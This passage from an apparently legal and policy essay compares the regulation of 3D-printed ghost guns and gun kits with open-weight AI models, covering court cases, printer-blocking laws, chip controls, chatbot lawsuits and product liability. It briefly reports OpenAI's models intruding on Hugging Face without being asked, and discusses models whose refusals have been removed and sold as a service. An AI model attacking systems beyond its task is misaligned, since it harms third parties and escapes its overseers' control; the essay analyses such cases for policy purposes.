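A gun from a shop has passed through a manufacturer and a dealer, and the law can regulate both. A 3D-printed gun starts as a computer file that someone designs and publishes. Strangers copy the file for free, and a person at home makes the gun on a machine that may have cost a few hundred dollars. The gun has no serial number, and no dealer has checked its owner. Open weights go through much the same steps before they reach the person in case C, who runs an altered model at home.

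People also make guns from kits of nearly finished parts. Americans call any home-made gun without a serial number a ghost gun. The government has tried to control both the files and the kits, with quite different results.

### The fight over the files

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, published files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The US State Department then told the company to take the files down, because posting them where foreigners could get them might count as exporting arms data without a licence. The company complied, but other sites already had copies. A government that treated publishing AI model weights as an export to every country would be using the same legal idea, and if it acted two days late, other sites would already have copies of the weights too.

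Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and lost the early rulings. In 2018 the Trump administration settled, agreeing to let the company publish its gun files and to pay about $40,000 of its legal costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop this, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release on 31 July 2018, the day before it was due. The government later moved control of most gun files from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which generally requires a licence to post ready-to-print files for anyone to download.

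New Jersey's attorney general separately threatened to sue in July 2018, and Defense Distributed stopped offering downloads but mailed the files to customers on USB drives instead. That November, the state made it a crime to distribute such files "by any means" to people in New Jersey who are not registered or licensed gun manufacturers. The company put the files back on its website in 2020, but it now screens visitors and turns away those in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. The law evidently changed the behaviour of a company the state could identify and find, but it can do much less about an anonymous person who uploads the same files to a foreign site.

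Defense Distributed argued that the New Jersey law violated its freedom of speech, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in February 2026. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment covers some computer code but not "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Courts have to consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. The company had not explained what its files did or expressed, and had declined a chance to add this to its complaint, so the court did not decide whether gun files are speech.

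The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code even without further signs of expression. A test based on actual use would probably make it harder to claim that all model weights are speech.

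Other states have followed New Jersey. Kiowa County Press' *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* lists six states that passed laws in 2026 on printed or unserialised guns: Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington. Some of these laws limit the distribution of design files.

### The rule on kits

Kits were easier for the government to regulate. Many took under half an hour to put together and required no more skill than assembling shop-bought furniture, according to The Trace (2024). Because a kit was not legally a gun, companies could sell it without a licence, a serial number or a background check.

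This changed in August 2022, when a new rule took effect. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that enforces gun law, began to treat some kits and unfinished parts as guns if a buyer could readily complete them. Sellers then needed a licence and had to add serial numbers, run background checks on buyers and keep records. People who could legally own a gun could still buy a kit, and the rule did not cover the design files.

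Manufacturers and gun owners sued. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, decided on 26 March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. The Court rejected only the claim that the rule contradicted the Gun Control Act on its face, and left room for challenges over particular products, as AmmoLand News' *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026) explains.

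The rule is less secure than it was after that decision. AmmoLand News, a gun-rights outlet, reported in April 2026 that within weeks the Justice Department had promised to revise the rule, decided to keep it, and then promised a revision again. In August, a federal judge in Texas held that the rule violates the Second Amendment because it conflicts with a colonial tradition of making guns at home, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*. The judge permanently barred the government from enforcing parts of the rule against Defense Distributed and current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). If anyone can join the group and gain this protection, the exception could cover a great many people.

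### Did enforcement work?

ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* counts the suspected home-made guns that police recovered and asked the agency to trace. The figures include devices that convert a gun to automatic fire.

| Year | Guns recovered and traced | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | |
| 2018 | 2,648 | +63% |
| 2019 | 5,926 | +124% |
| 2020 | 8,504 | +44% |
| 2021 | 19,273 | +127% |
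| 2022 | 27,232 | +41% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | +1% |

The count almost stopped rising in the first full year of the kit rule. This fits the rule having worked, but it isn't strong evidence, because the count depends on how many police forces recognise and report these guns. ATF spent those years training officers to do both. Outside California, the yearly average rose from 3,421 in 2017–2021 to 16,799 in 2022–2023, and ATF attributes the national rise partly to better reporting. If reporting was still improving in 2023, a nearly flat count could hide a real fall.

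Local figures are more encouraging. According to The Trace, California police recovered nearly 11,000 ghost guns in 2021 and more than 23% fewer in 2023. Recoveries of ordinary guns in the state stayed about level, so a general fall in crime can't easily explain the drop. Between 2022 and 2023, ghost gun recoveries fell from 516 to 347 in Baltimore, from 500 to 407 in Washington, D.C., and from 54 to 21 in Pittsburgh. Times of San Diego (2025) reported that San Diego County's fell from 210 in 2023 to 129 in 2024.

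It is unclear how much of this decline the federal rule caused. California had its own strict laws, and its decline began in 2022, a year in which the federal rule was in force for only the last four months. San Diego County credits targeted policing, legal action and prevention work. Cities and states were also suing the sellers.

The lawsuits and the rule together had a clear effect on Polymer80, which made more than 88% of the identifiable ghost guns that police recovered nationwide between 2017 and 2021. The company had effectively closed by 2024. Recoveries of its guns fell 43% between 2022 and 2024 in the cities surveyed by Everytown (2025), a gun control group. Everytown claims some of the credit for its own campaign, and recoveries of all crime guns were also falling, though a 43% drop is large.

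Some sellers ignored the rule. The Trace (2025) checked the websites of 12 retailers known for ghost gun kits and found at least four still offering them. Others adapted, such as Defense Distributed, which now concentrates on selling a desktop machine that cuts gun frames from metal at home.

Printed guns have become more common in the meantime. In 20 cities with five years of data, police recovered 32 in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025). Printing may be replacing kits, but so far on a much smaller scale, since the fall in California alone was about 2,500 guns in two years.

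### What recovery counts leave out

ATF warns in *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* that traced guns are not a random sample, that police don't trace every crime gun, and that some traced guns were never used in a crime. California has required owners to register home-made guns since 2019, and *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* notes that some of the later rise in its count may come from police enforcing that law. ATF's and California's counts also disagree. ATF's total for the state in 2022 and 2023 is 21,123, more than the state's own falling figures could add up to.

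Recovered guns are also a tiny share of the home-made guns that exist. Fletcher, Azrael and Miller (2026), in *Privately made firearm in the US*, surveyed a representative sample of American adults in December 2024 and estimated that 2.9 million adults own about 10.1 million home-made guns. Police recovered and traced about one home-made gun in 2023 for every 370 in that estimate. Owners had built 34% of the guns from kits and 32% from unfinished parts, and had 3D-printed 16%. The estimate depends on answers from only 138 owners, so the true total could be quite different.

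The survey also gives some evidence about the rule without relying on the police. Among owners whose latest home-made gun was less than two years old, 67% said they had gone through a background check for it, compared with 45% of those whose latest was older. The group with newer guns had only 40 people, and the researchers say their sample was too small to test the rule itself. Both groups had also chosen to tell a survey company about their guns, which a trafficker might not do.

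The evidence suggests that action against kit sellers reduced the supply of the ghost guns that are easiest to make, at least in some places. The effect took years to appear, and millions of guns remained in private hands.

### What would be the kit for an AI model?

The kit rule worked, to the extent that it did, because kits were physical objects with only one purpose, a few companies sold most of them, and each new gun needed another kit. The files for 3D-printed guns also had only one purpose, but they had none of the other properties, and they stayed available throughout. To copy this success with open models, a government would need to find something similar that their users have to buy.

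| Possible equivalent | How it resembles a kit | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips | Physical, with few makers | One chip runs any model for years |
| Gaming card | A home user may need to buy one | Nearly all buyers have harmless uses for it |
| Rented computing | The customer keeps needing more | The provider doesn't usually see which model is running |
| Hosted access to an altered model | Little skill needed, and the seller knows the product | The customer can download a copy instead |

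A rule on chips would be more like a rule on metalworking tools than one on gun kits. Chips are physical, as gun kits are, but almost nobody buys a graphics card to run an altered model.

The closest match is probably a company that sells access to models with their refusals already removed. Like Polymer80, it makes a job that needs some skill easy for people who have none. It also has to keep serving its customers, since every answer comes from its machines. A law could give such a company the same duties as any other host, and the authorities could find it through its advertising and payments. A download site that offers weights with the refusals already removed is similarly convenient, but it has no further role once somebody has a copy.

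Closing a hosting service would probably drive more of its customers to substitutes than closing Polymer80 did. Someone who loses access to a hosted model can download the same weights and get the same answers, as long as they have or can rent a powerful enough computer, whereas someone who can't buy a kit has to learn to print or machine a gun and may end up with a worse one.

Police would also find it harder to tell whether the rule was working. They can recover and count ghost guns at crime scenes, but an altered model leaves behind only its answers and whatever someone did with them. Statistics on ghost guns are poor, and governments are likely to have even worse data on altered models.

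The police do catch people who make guns at home, often because they sell them. ATF describes a Wisconsin man with several 3D printers in his basement who was trading guns for methamphetamine and received 46 months in prison. Unlicensed private dealing featured in 64% of the home-made gun trafficking cases in which ATF identified how the guns reached the market. Selling altered models, or attacks carried out with them, would expose a person in the same way, but this would not help catch the person in case C, who deals with nobody.

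In one respect, AI is easier to control than printed guns. Few companies can train a frontier model, whereas a hobbyist can design a new gun, so stopping one publisher of gun designs leaves many others. The Liberator shows what happens if the government waits until after publication, but not that acting earlier would fail.

### Printers that refuse to print guns

New York and California have now decided to regulate 3D printers. According to Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, this approach is new because it targets the equipment instead of the people who make the guns. It resembles Jeremy Howard's suggestion that governments harden DNA printers and leave computers alone.

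New York's governor signed the first such law on 27 May 2026 (*As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*). California's AB 2047 passed its final Assembly vote 60 to 18 on 31 August (LegiScan, *CA AB2047*, 2026) and became law on 26 September (GovBuddy, *AB 2047*, 2026).

Under both laws, experts will set standards for software that compares every design sent to a printer with a library of gun parts and rejects those that look similar. The requirement starts in 2029, but New York can postpone it if its study group finds the technology isn't ready (Fortune, 2026). California will ban the sale or transfer of printers without the software and make it a crime to knowingly disable the software with a prohibited intent. The June version of California's bill required manufacturers to attest that their printers complied and the state's Department of Justice to keep a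 list, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers the idea impossible to implement. Its *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) warns of risks to privacy, free speech and consumer rights. EFF's *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* adds that manufacturers could use the law to lock in customers and collect their data, and that people commit nearly all gun violence with commercially made guns. These are serious drawbacks for a measure that nobody has yet shown to work. The laws also leave existing printers in use, and Lieb reports that there are over 3 million worldwide. But two large states might persuade manufacturers to add the software everywhere, as *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* predicts.

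### Controls built into chips

Some researchers and legislators want similar controls in AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, so that officials could tell if someone had smuggled them abroad. Researchers have also proposed chips that stop working unless the owner renews a licence, chips that can connect to only a limited number of other chips, and chips that keep records an inspector could use to check what a company had trained.

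None of these designs tries to recognise a dangerous request, and a chip would be badly placed to do so. A 3D printer receives the shape of the object it will make, so software can at least compare that shape with known gun parts. A chip running a model receives numbers to multiply and add, and it uses the same weights and the same kinds of calculation whether the model is writing a chemistry lesson or instructions for making a poison.

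A chip could instead block particular models by checking their weights against a list of banned files. But changing a single weight gives the file a different digital fingerprint, and fine-tuning changes many, so an altered model would no longer match the list. A chip that runs only approved models, roughly as game consoles run only approved games, would be harder to evade. It would also stop people from training or altering their own models without permission, and would give enormous power to whoever ran the list.

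In 2021, Nvidia sold gaming cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed it down, so that more cards would go to people who played games. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model. By May 2022, a mining company had published a program that bypassed the limit completely. Mining Ethereum meant repeating one well-known calculation, which should be far easier to detect than a harmful question to a chatbot.

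Chip controls have one advantage over printer blocking. Many companies make 3D printers, but only a handful design the most advanced AI chips and even fewer can manufacture them, so a single country's law could affect most of the world's supply. Location checks and licences are therefore promising for data centres, where a company needs thousands of new chips and the authorities can visit the building. They would help to enforce export controls and rules on large training runs, but they would not stop people from running downloaded models on gaming cards they already own.

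## Product liability and the makers of AI models

A law that requires 3D printers to block the printing of guns puts a duty on the printers' makers. Product liability law already puts a similar duty on the makers of almost everything people buy. Someone injured by a defective product can sue the manufacturer, even if they bought it from somebody else or were only standing nearby.

This complicates Perault's comparison with a hammer. If the head flies off and blinds a carpenter, the carpenter can sue the company that made the hammer. In a 1916 case, Donald MacPherson had been injured when the wooden spokes of a wheel on his Buick crumbled as he drove. Another company had made the wheel and a dealer had sold him the car, but New York's highest court held Buick responsible because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the fault. The court judged what Buick had done in its factory, even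 though the car hurt nobody until MacPherson drove it.

The law therefore doesn't normally hold only the user responsible. Product liability still burdens a manufacturer much less than a licensing requirement would, because the manufacturer needs no permission to sell and pays only after a defect has hurt someone.

### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its maker's design, like one bottle in a batch with cracked glass. The manufacturer is liable even if it was careful. AI models rarely have this kind of defect, since every copy of the weights is identical unless the file is damaged.

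A design defect affects every unit. Many American courts look for one with a risk-utility test, which compares a design's dangers with the cost of avoiding them. The injured person usually has to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have made the product safer. Suppose a guard adds $10 to the cost of a saw and prevents one $50,000 injury for every thousand saws. The guard prevents $50 of expected harm per saw, so leaving it off is probably a defect. Leaving it off probably wouldn't be a defect if the guard cost $200 or made the saw useless for ordinary work.

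California also lets people argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If they use the risk-utility test instead, they only have to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Most of the lawsuits over ChatGPT are in California.

A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable danger. A warning doesn't excuse a design that the manufacturer could easily have made safer.

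### Misuse, components and later changes

Manufacturers have to plan for some misuse. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though its maker meant it for sitting.

The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable for a sound component if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into a product and the combination was dangerous. A company that merely sells standard screws doesn't have to check every machine they go into.

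Courts disagree about whether a manufacturer is liable when somebody alters its product after the sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the buyer of a plastic-moulding machine had cut a hole in its safety gate, and a worker's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't responsible for a change that destroyed a key safety feature, even if the change was foreseeable. Courts in many other states hold the manufacturer responsible if it should have foreseen the change. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder whose guard somebody had removed, New York's highest court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people of the danger of using an altered machine.

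### The chatbot lawsuits

The first difficulty in applying this law to AI is that strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, covers products but generally not services. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, so it is unclear how many will extend strict liability to language models.

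The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate celebrities and fictional people. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked before and after running the company.

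In May 2025, the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. A judge at that stage has to assume that the allegations are true, so the order decided only what Garcia could try to prove. Courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products, so the judge held that the app was a product only so far as the claims arose from its design. Garcia complained, for example, that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had its characters imitate human mannerisms. The judge relied partly on an earlier Florida case in which the ride-hailing company Lyft's app had allegedly distracted a driver. That claim also concerned how the app worked, not any idea it expressed.

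The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. The judge agreed that the defendants could rely on their users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

The judge's reasons for finding a duty of care are relevant to open models. Under Florida law, someone who creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control that risk. A developer gives up most of its control when it publishes a model's weights, so a court would have to decide whether the control it had before then is enough to create a duty.

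The judge also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's model and had supplied computing power suited to Character Technologies' needs. The judge said it wouldn't have been enough if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. On that reasoning, publishing a research paper doesn't make a company liable for other people's products. Publishing weights is closer to supplying a part, because the finished product runs on the weights themselves.

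The judge refused to let the defendants appeal early (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this lawsuit and those of several other families (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). No jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

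*Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a California teenager who died by suicide filed in August 2025, may test the same questions. They claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). This is in effect an argument about a reasonable alternative design, and it is strong if they can prove it, because OpenAI would already have had the safer design. OpenAI answered that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). That defence depends partly on whether OpenAI should have expected such use.

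In February 2026, a California court brought *Raine* and eleven other cases together under one judge (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and the families' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In April, a federal judge declined to pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and himself, but did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective (Daily Journal, 2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

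State governments have also sued, Florida in June and eight more on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they weren't. Such a claim depends on what a company said about its product, so it would be harder to use against a developer that publishes weights with a frank warning. The states also cite the intrusion at Hugging Face, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the way OpenAI tested autonomous agents. If that claim succeeds, liability would extend to a model that the company had never released.

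The closest guide to how a jury might view AI makers is a social media case. In March 2026, a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). It awarded a young user $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages (Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026)). Because a chatbot writes its own answers instead of passing on other people's posts, its maker may be easier to blame. But $6 million is a small sum for either defendant, and would matter to them only if many similar verdicts followed.

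### The EU's new directive

The European Union has settled by legislation some questions that American courts are still debating. Member states must apply Directive 2024/2853 from 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date (European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*). Models published earlier, such as Kimi K3, stay under the 1985 rules, which did not make clear whether software was a product.

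Under the new directive, software is a product, whether a customer stores it on a device or uses it over the internet. The text on Lexaris adds that the law should treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". Weights are neither source code nor ordinary information, so a developer that publishes only weights might dispute whether it has supplied a product.

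A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale if it still controls the product, for instance by supplying updates. If it fails to provide an update needed for safety, it can't avoid liability by showing that the product was safe when sold. This rule suits hosted models well because their developers can update them directly. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

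An injured person's claim becomes easier to prove. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. Few people could show which of a model's billions of weights caused a bad answer, so this presumption could decide many AI cases. The company can still try to rebut it.

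Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others takes on the manufacturer's liability. A business that removes a model's refusals and sells access to the result would therefore be liable for its changes.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, to avoid discouraging research and innovation (EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). Buytaert argues similarly on dri.es that the Drupal project isn't responsible for a fraudulent website merely because the fraudster used its code. If a company builds the excluded software into a commercial product, an injured person can sue the company but not the volunteers who developed the software.

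A free download can still count as commercial. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can, for example, according to IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. Moonshot publishes weights and also sells access to the same models, so a court could well see its free release as part of its business. A university that published a model for research would have a much better claim to the exclusion. The exclusion also requires that people can freely use and modify the software, so GLM-5.3 might not qualify, because its licence includes a security review for the largest companies.

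Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, or the loss of private data. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the company would have to rely on other national law.

### Liability bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals, states and the US Attorney General sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer. Foreign developers would have to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers. This would make it easier to start a lawsuit against them but wouldn't give a court any assets to seize.

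In October 2026, a House Democrat put forward a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The SAFE AI Act's liability clause covers harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions. This closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody at OpenAI asked the models to attack another company and the victim wasn't a customer. But the clause fits the person in case C badly, because a model that helps its user attack someone is doing what the user intended. Congress could extend the clause to actions the developer didn't intend, but it would then cover almost every misuse of an open model.

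### An altered open-weight model

Suppose the person in case C uses an altered model to shut down a hospital's computers, the delay injures a patient, and the patient sues the developer. The criminal's choice to do the harm raises a separate defence, which we leave aside for now.

The patient first has to show that the developer's product was defective when it was published. The original model refused to help with such attacks, so the developer will argue that it supplied a safe product and someone else made it unsafe. The patient will reply that a safeguard that a stranger can remove in an afternoon was never adequate, just as a saw guard held on with tape would not be.

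The patient should easily win on foreseeability, because developers know how cheaply other people can alter their models. Under New York's rule in *Robinson*, the claim would still fail, because removing a model's refusals destroys a key safety feature. In a state where the only test is whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the change, the claim would survive. A warning would make little difference in either state, since a criminal who removes the refusals already knows what they were for.

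The hardest question is whether the developer could have used a safer design and still published the model. For biology, filtering dangerous material out of the training data may have been such a design. A developer that skipped this filtering and published a model able to help make a pathogen would have trouble arguing that its design was reasonable.

Filtering is less promising for hacking, so the patient might propose hosting the model as the safer design. The developer would answer that a hosted model is a different product, since it can't run privately or offline and customers can't freely alter it. American courts are usually reluctant to call a whole category of product defective when no safer version exists, though they can if its benefits are very small compared with its dangers. Open models have large benefits, so I think this patient would probably lose in most states.

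That result is uncomfortable, since a developer could escape liability precisely because it had no way to make its open model safe. The patient could instead sue for ordinary negligence, arguing that a careful developer would not have published the model at all. The developer's own tests could be used as evidence. If they showed that an altered copy could attack hospitals far better than any model already available, publishing the original may have been careless even if nobody could have made it safer.

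The patient also has to prove which model the attacker used. Unless the police find the attacker's computer, the patient may not know whom to sue.

### Harms too large to pay for

Liability works by making a company compare the cost of a precaution with the damages the precaution would avoid. The comparison goes wrong if the harm is much larger than the company's assets. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and spending $2 million on extra care would cut the chance to 0.2%.

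| Invented figures | Without the care | With the care | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the public | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Expected liability, $50 million in assets | $0.5 million | $0.1 million | $0.4 million |
| Expected liability, $250 million in assets | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Expected liability, $1 billion or more in assets | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |

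The precaution costs $2 million and prevents $8 million of expected harm, so it benefits society. But a company with $50 million in assets can lose only that much, however bad the disaster is, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by just $0.4 million. If the company considers only money, it won't take the precaution. A company needs more than $250 million in assets for the reduction in liability alone to exceed the cost.

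The largest developers have far more than that, but the same problem arises with larger harms. If the harm were $1 trillion and the probabilities were the same, the care would be worth up to $8 billion to society, but a company with $250 billion in assets would spend at most $2 billion on it. Only assets that a court can reach count, and a developer in Beijing with no American business may have none.

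Shavell set out when regulation works better than liability in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*. He compared them on four points:

- If companies know more than the state about the risks and the cost of precautions, liability is better, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- If companies couldn't pay for the full harm, regulation is better.
- If companies would often escape a lawsuit, for instance because victims can't trace the cause, regulation is better.
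- Liability usually costs less to administer, because courts act only when harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check everyone.

Liability works fairly well for a harmful chatbot answer, because the company knows its product better than any official does, can pay for one person's injury, and has the conversation on its servers. It works badly for an attack with an altered open model, because the harm may exceed the developer's assets and the victims may never learn which model was involved. In both cases developers still know more than regulators, which is a reason to require testing and disclosure instead of having officials design the safeguards. Shavell concluded that society should often use regulation and liability together, with regulation setting a minimum and liability encouraging companies to do more where they know of a cheap precaution.

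### Compulsory insurance and punitive damages

Defenders of liability propose to address the problem of limited assets by making developers buy insurance. An insurer that promised to pay the full $1 billion would have to charge at least $10 million without the extra care and $2 million with it. The small developer would then save $8 million in premiums by spending $2 million on the extra care. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company with $50 million has little reason to insure against losses it could never pay itself.

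The insurer must also be able to check that the developer is taking care, because charging careful and careless companies the same premium removes the incentive to be careful. Insurers have very little history from which to price a catastrophe caused by AI, and nobody could offer full cover for the worst cases. American nuclear law deals with a similar problem by requiring each operator to buy private insurance and all operators to contribute after a serious accident, but it also caps their total liability. A shared fund of this kind would give AI developers a reason to watch each other, although they would still not pay for harm above the cap.

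A regulator could easily enforce a rule requiring developers to show proof of insurance before they publish a model. Insurers would then in practice help decide which models are released, since a high enough premium has the same effect as refusing coverage. The requirement might be hard on universities and small developers, so a legislature would need to limit it to models with dangerous abilities.

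Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed another solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He points out that nobody can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or destroys the courts. He would therefore have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse, so that the company pays for that risk before a catastrophe happens.

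Suppose the careless company in the example also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident with $1 million of harm, and the same $2 million of care cuts that chance to 2%. Ordinary compensation for the smaller accident adds only $80,000 to what the company saves by taking care. But if a court would award $20 million in total for the smaller accident, taking care would save the company $1.6 million in expected damages from that accident and $0.4 million from the large one. The total equals the $2 million cost of care, and the company could pay the award.

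American law makes this difficult. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil wants to relax. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. With $1 million in compensation, a court could therefore usually add no more than about $9 million. The care would then save the company $1.2 million in expected damages, which is still less than the care costs.

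Weil's method also depends on a smaller accident happening first and on somebody tracing it to the developer. The break-in at Hugging Face was a smaller accident that could be traced, because the attacking models belonged to a known company that had kept records. If an open model were running on private machines, several small accidents might happen before a large one without anyone connecting them to the same weights.

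## Liability when a criminal misuses the product: gun makers and model developers

Even if the injured hospital patient can show that the developer was careless, the developer can also argue in its defence that a criminal, not the developer, deliberately attacked the hospital, using a copy of the model that the developer knew nothing about. American gun makers have relied on the same defence for decades, and the law that applies to them came partly from judges and partly from Congress.

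### When someone else's crime is no defence

A person suing for negligence must prove that the defendant's carelessness was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning that it was connected closely enough to the injury for the law to hold the defendant responsible. A gun can't be made without steel, but a steel mill's connection to a shooting is too remote for liability.

A deliberate crime often breaks the legal connection between someone else's earlier carelessness and the injury, but generally not when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A landlord who leaves a street door unlocked for months can be liable to a tenant attacked by an intruder, because the lock was there to keep intruders out. Similarly, a developer whose own tests showed that altered copies of its model could shut down hospitals would struggle to argue that such an attack was too remote for liability.

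The developer could still argue that it had no duty to protect the patient from strangers, which is often the harder argument for a plaintiff to defeat. It could also argue that publishing the model made no difference if the attacker could have used an equally capable model from another company, since the attack would probably have happened anyway. This second argument is weaker when the model is far more capable than those already available.

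Negligent entrustment and public nuisance claims also matter for guns. Negligent entrustment means supplying something dangerous to a particular person who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by everyone, such as safe streets. Cities tried nuisance claims because they could sue without matching each gun to a victim.

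### The city lawsuits and the 2005 Act

In 1998, Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors for the extra costs that gun violence imposed on its police, fire department and hospitals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). New Orleans argued instead that makers should have used technology that lets only a gun's owner fire it.

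Courts disagreed about these claims. New York's highest court held in 2001 that gun makers owed no general duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, and the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's case in 2004. But Ohio's Supreme Court let a similar suit by Cincinnati proceed in 2002. The next year, a federal judge in New York found after a trial that the industry had created a public nuisance, though he dismissed the case because the group that brought it lacked standing.

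Congress then passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which President Bush signed in October 2005. It bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over other people's criminal misuse of their products. Its sponsor, Senator Larry Craig, said it would end "abusive litigation". Senator Dianne Feinstein objected that companies can ordinarily be liable for their own negligence even if somebody else is liable too. Opponents also pointed out that only 57 of 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 involved the gun industry. The number of suits is a poor measure of the financial danger, since one large verdict can ruin a company.

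Cohen (2005), in *Limiting Tort Liability of Gun Manufacturers and Gun Sellers*, counts six exceptions. They allow:

- suits against someone convicted of transferring a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it in a serious crime
- suits against a seller for negligent entrustment, or for negligence that consists of breaking a safety law
- suits over a knowing violation of a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm
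- claims for breach of contract or warranty
- claims for defects in design or manufacture
- enforcement of federal gun law by the Attorney General.

The exception for defects does not apply if someone fires the gun in a deliberate criminal act, because the Act treats that act as the only proximate cause of the harm. Congress thus settled a question that had divided the courts. Gun makers' immunity is therefore poor evidence of what ordinary tort law requires, and AI developers have no equivalent statute.

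### How plaintiffs got round the immunity

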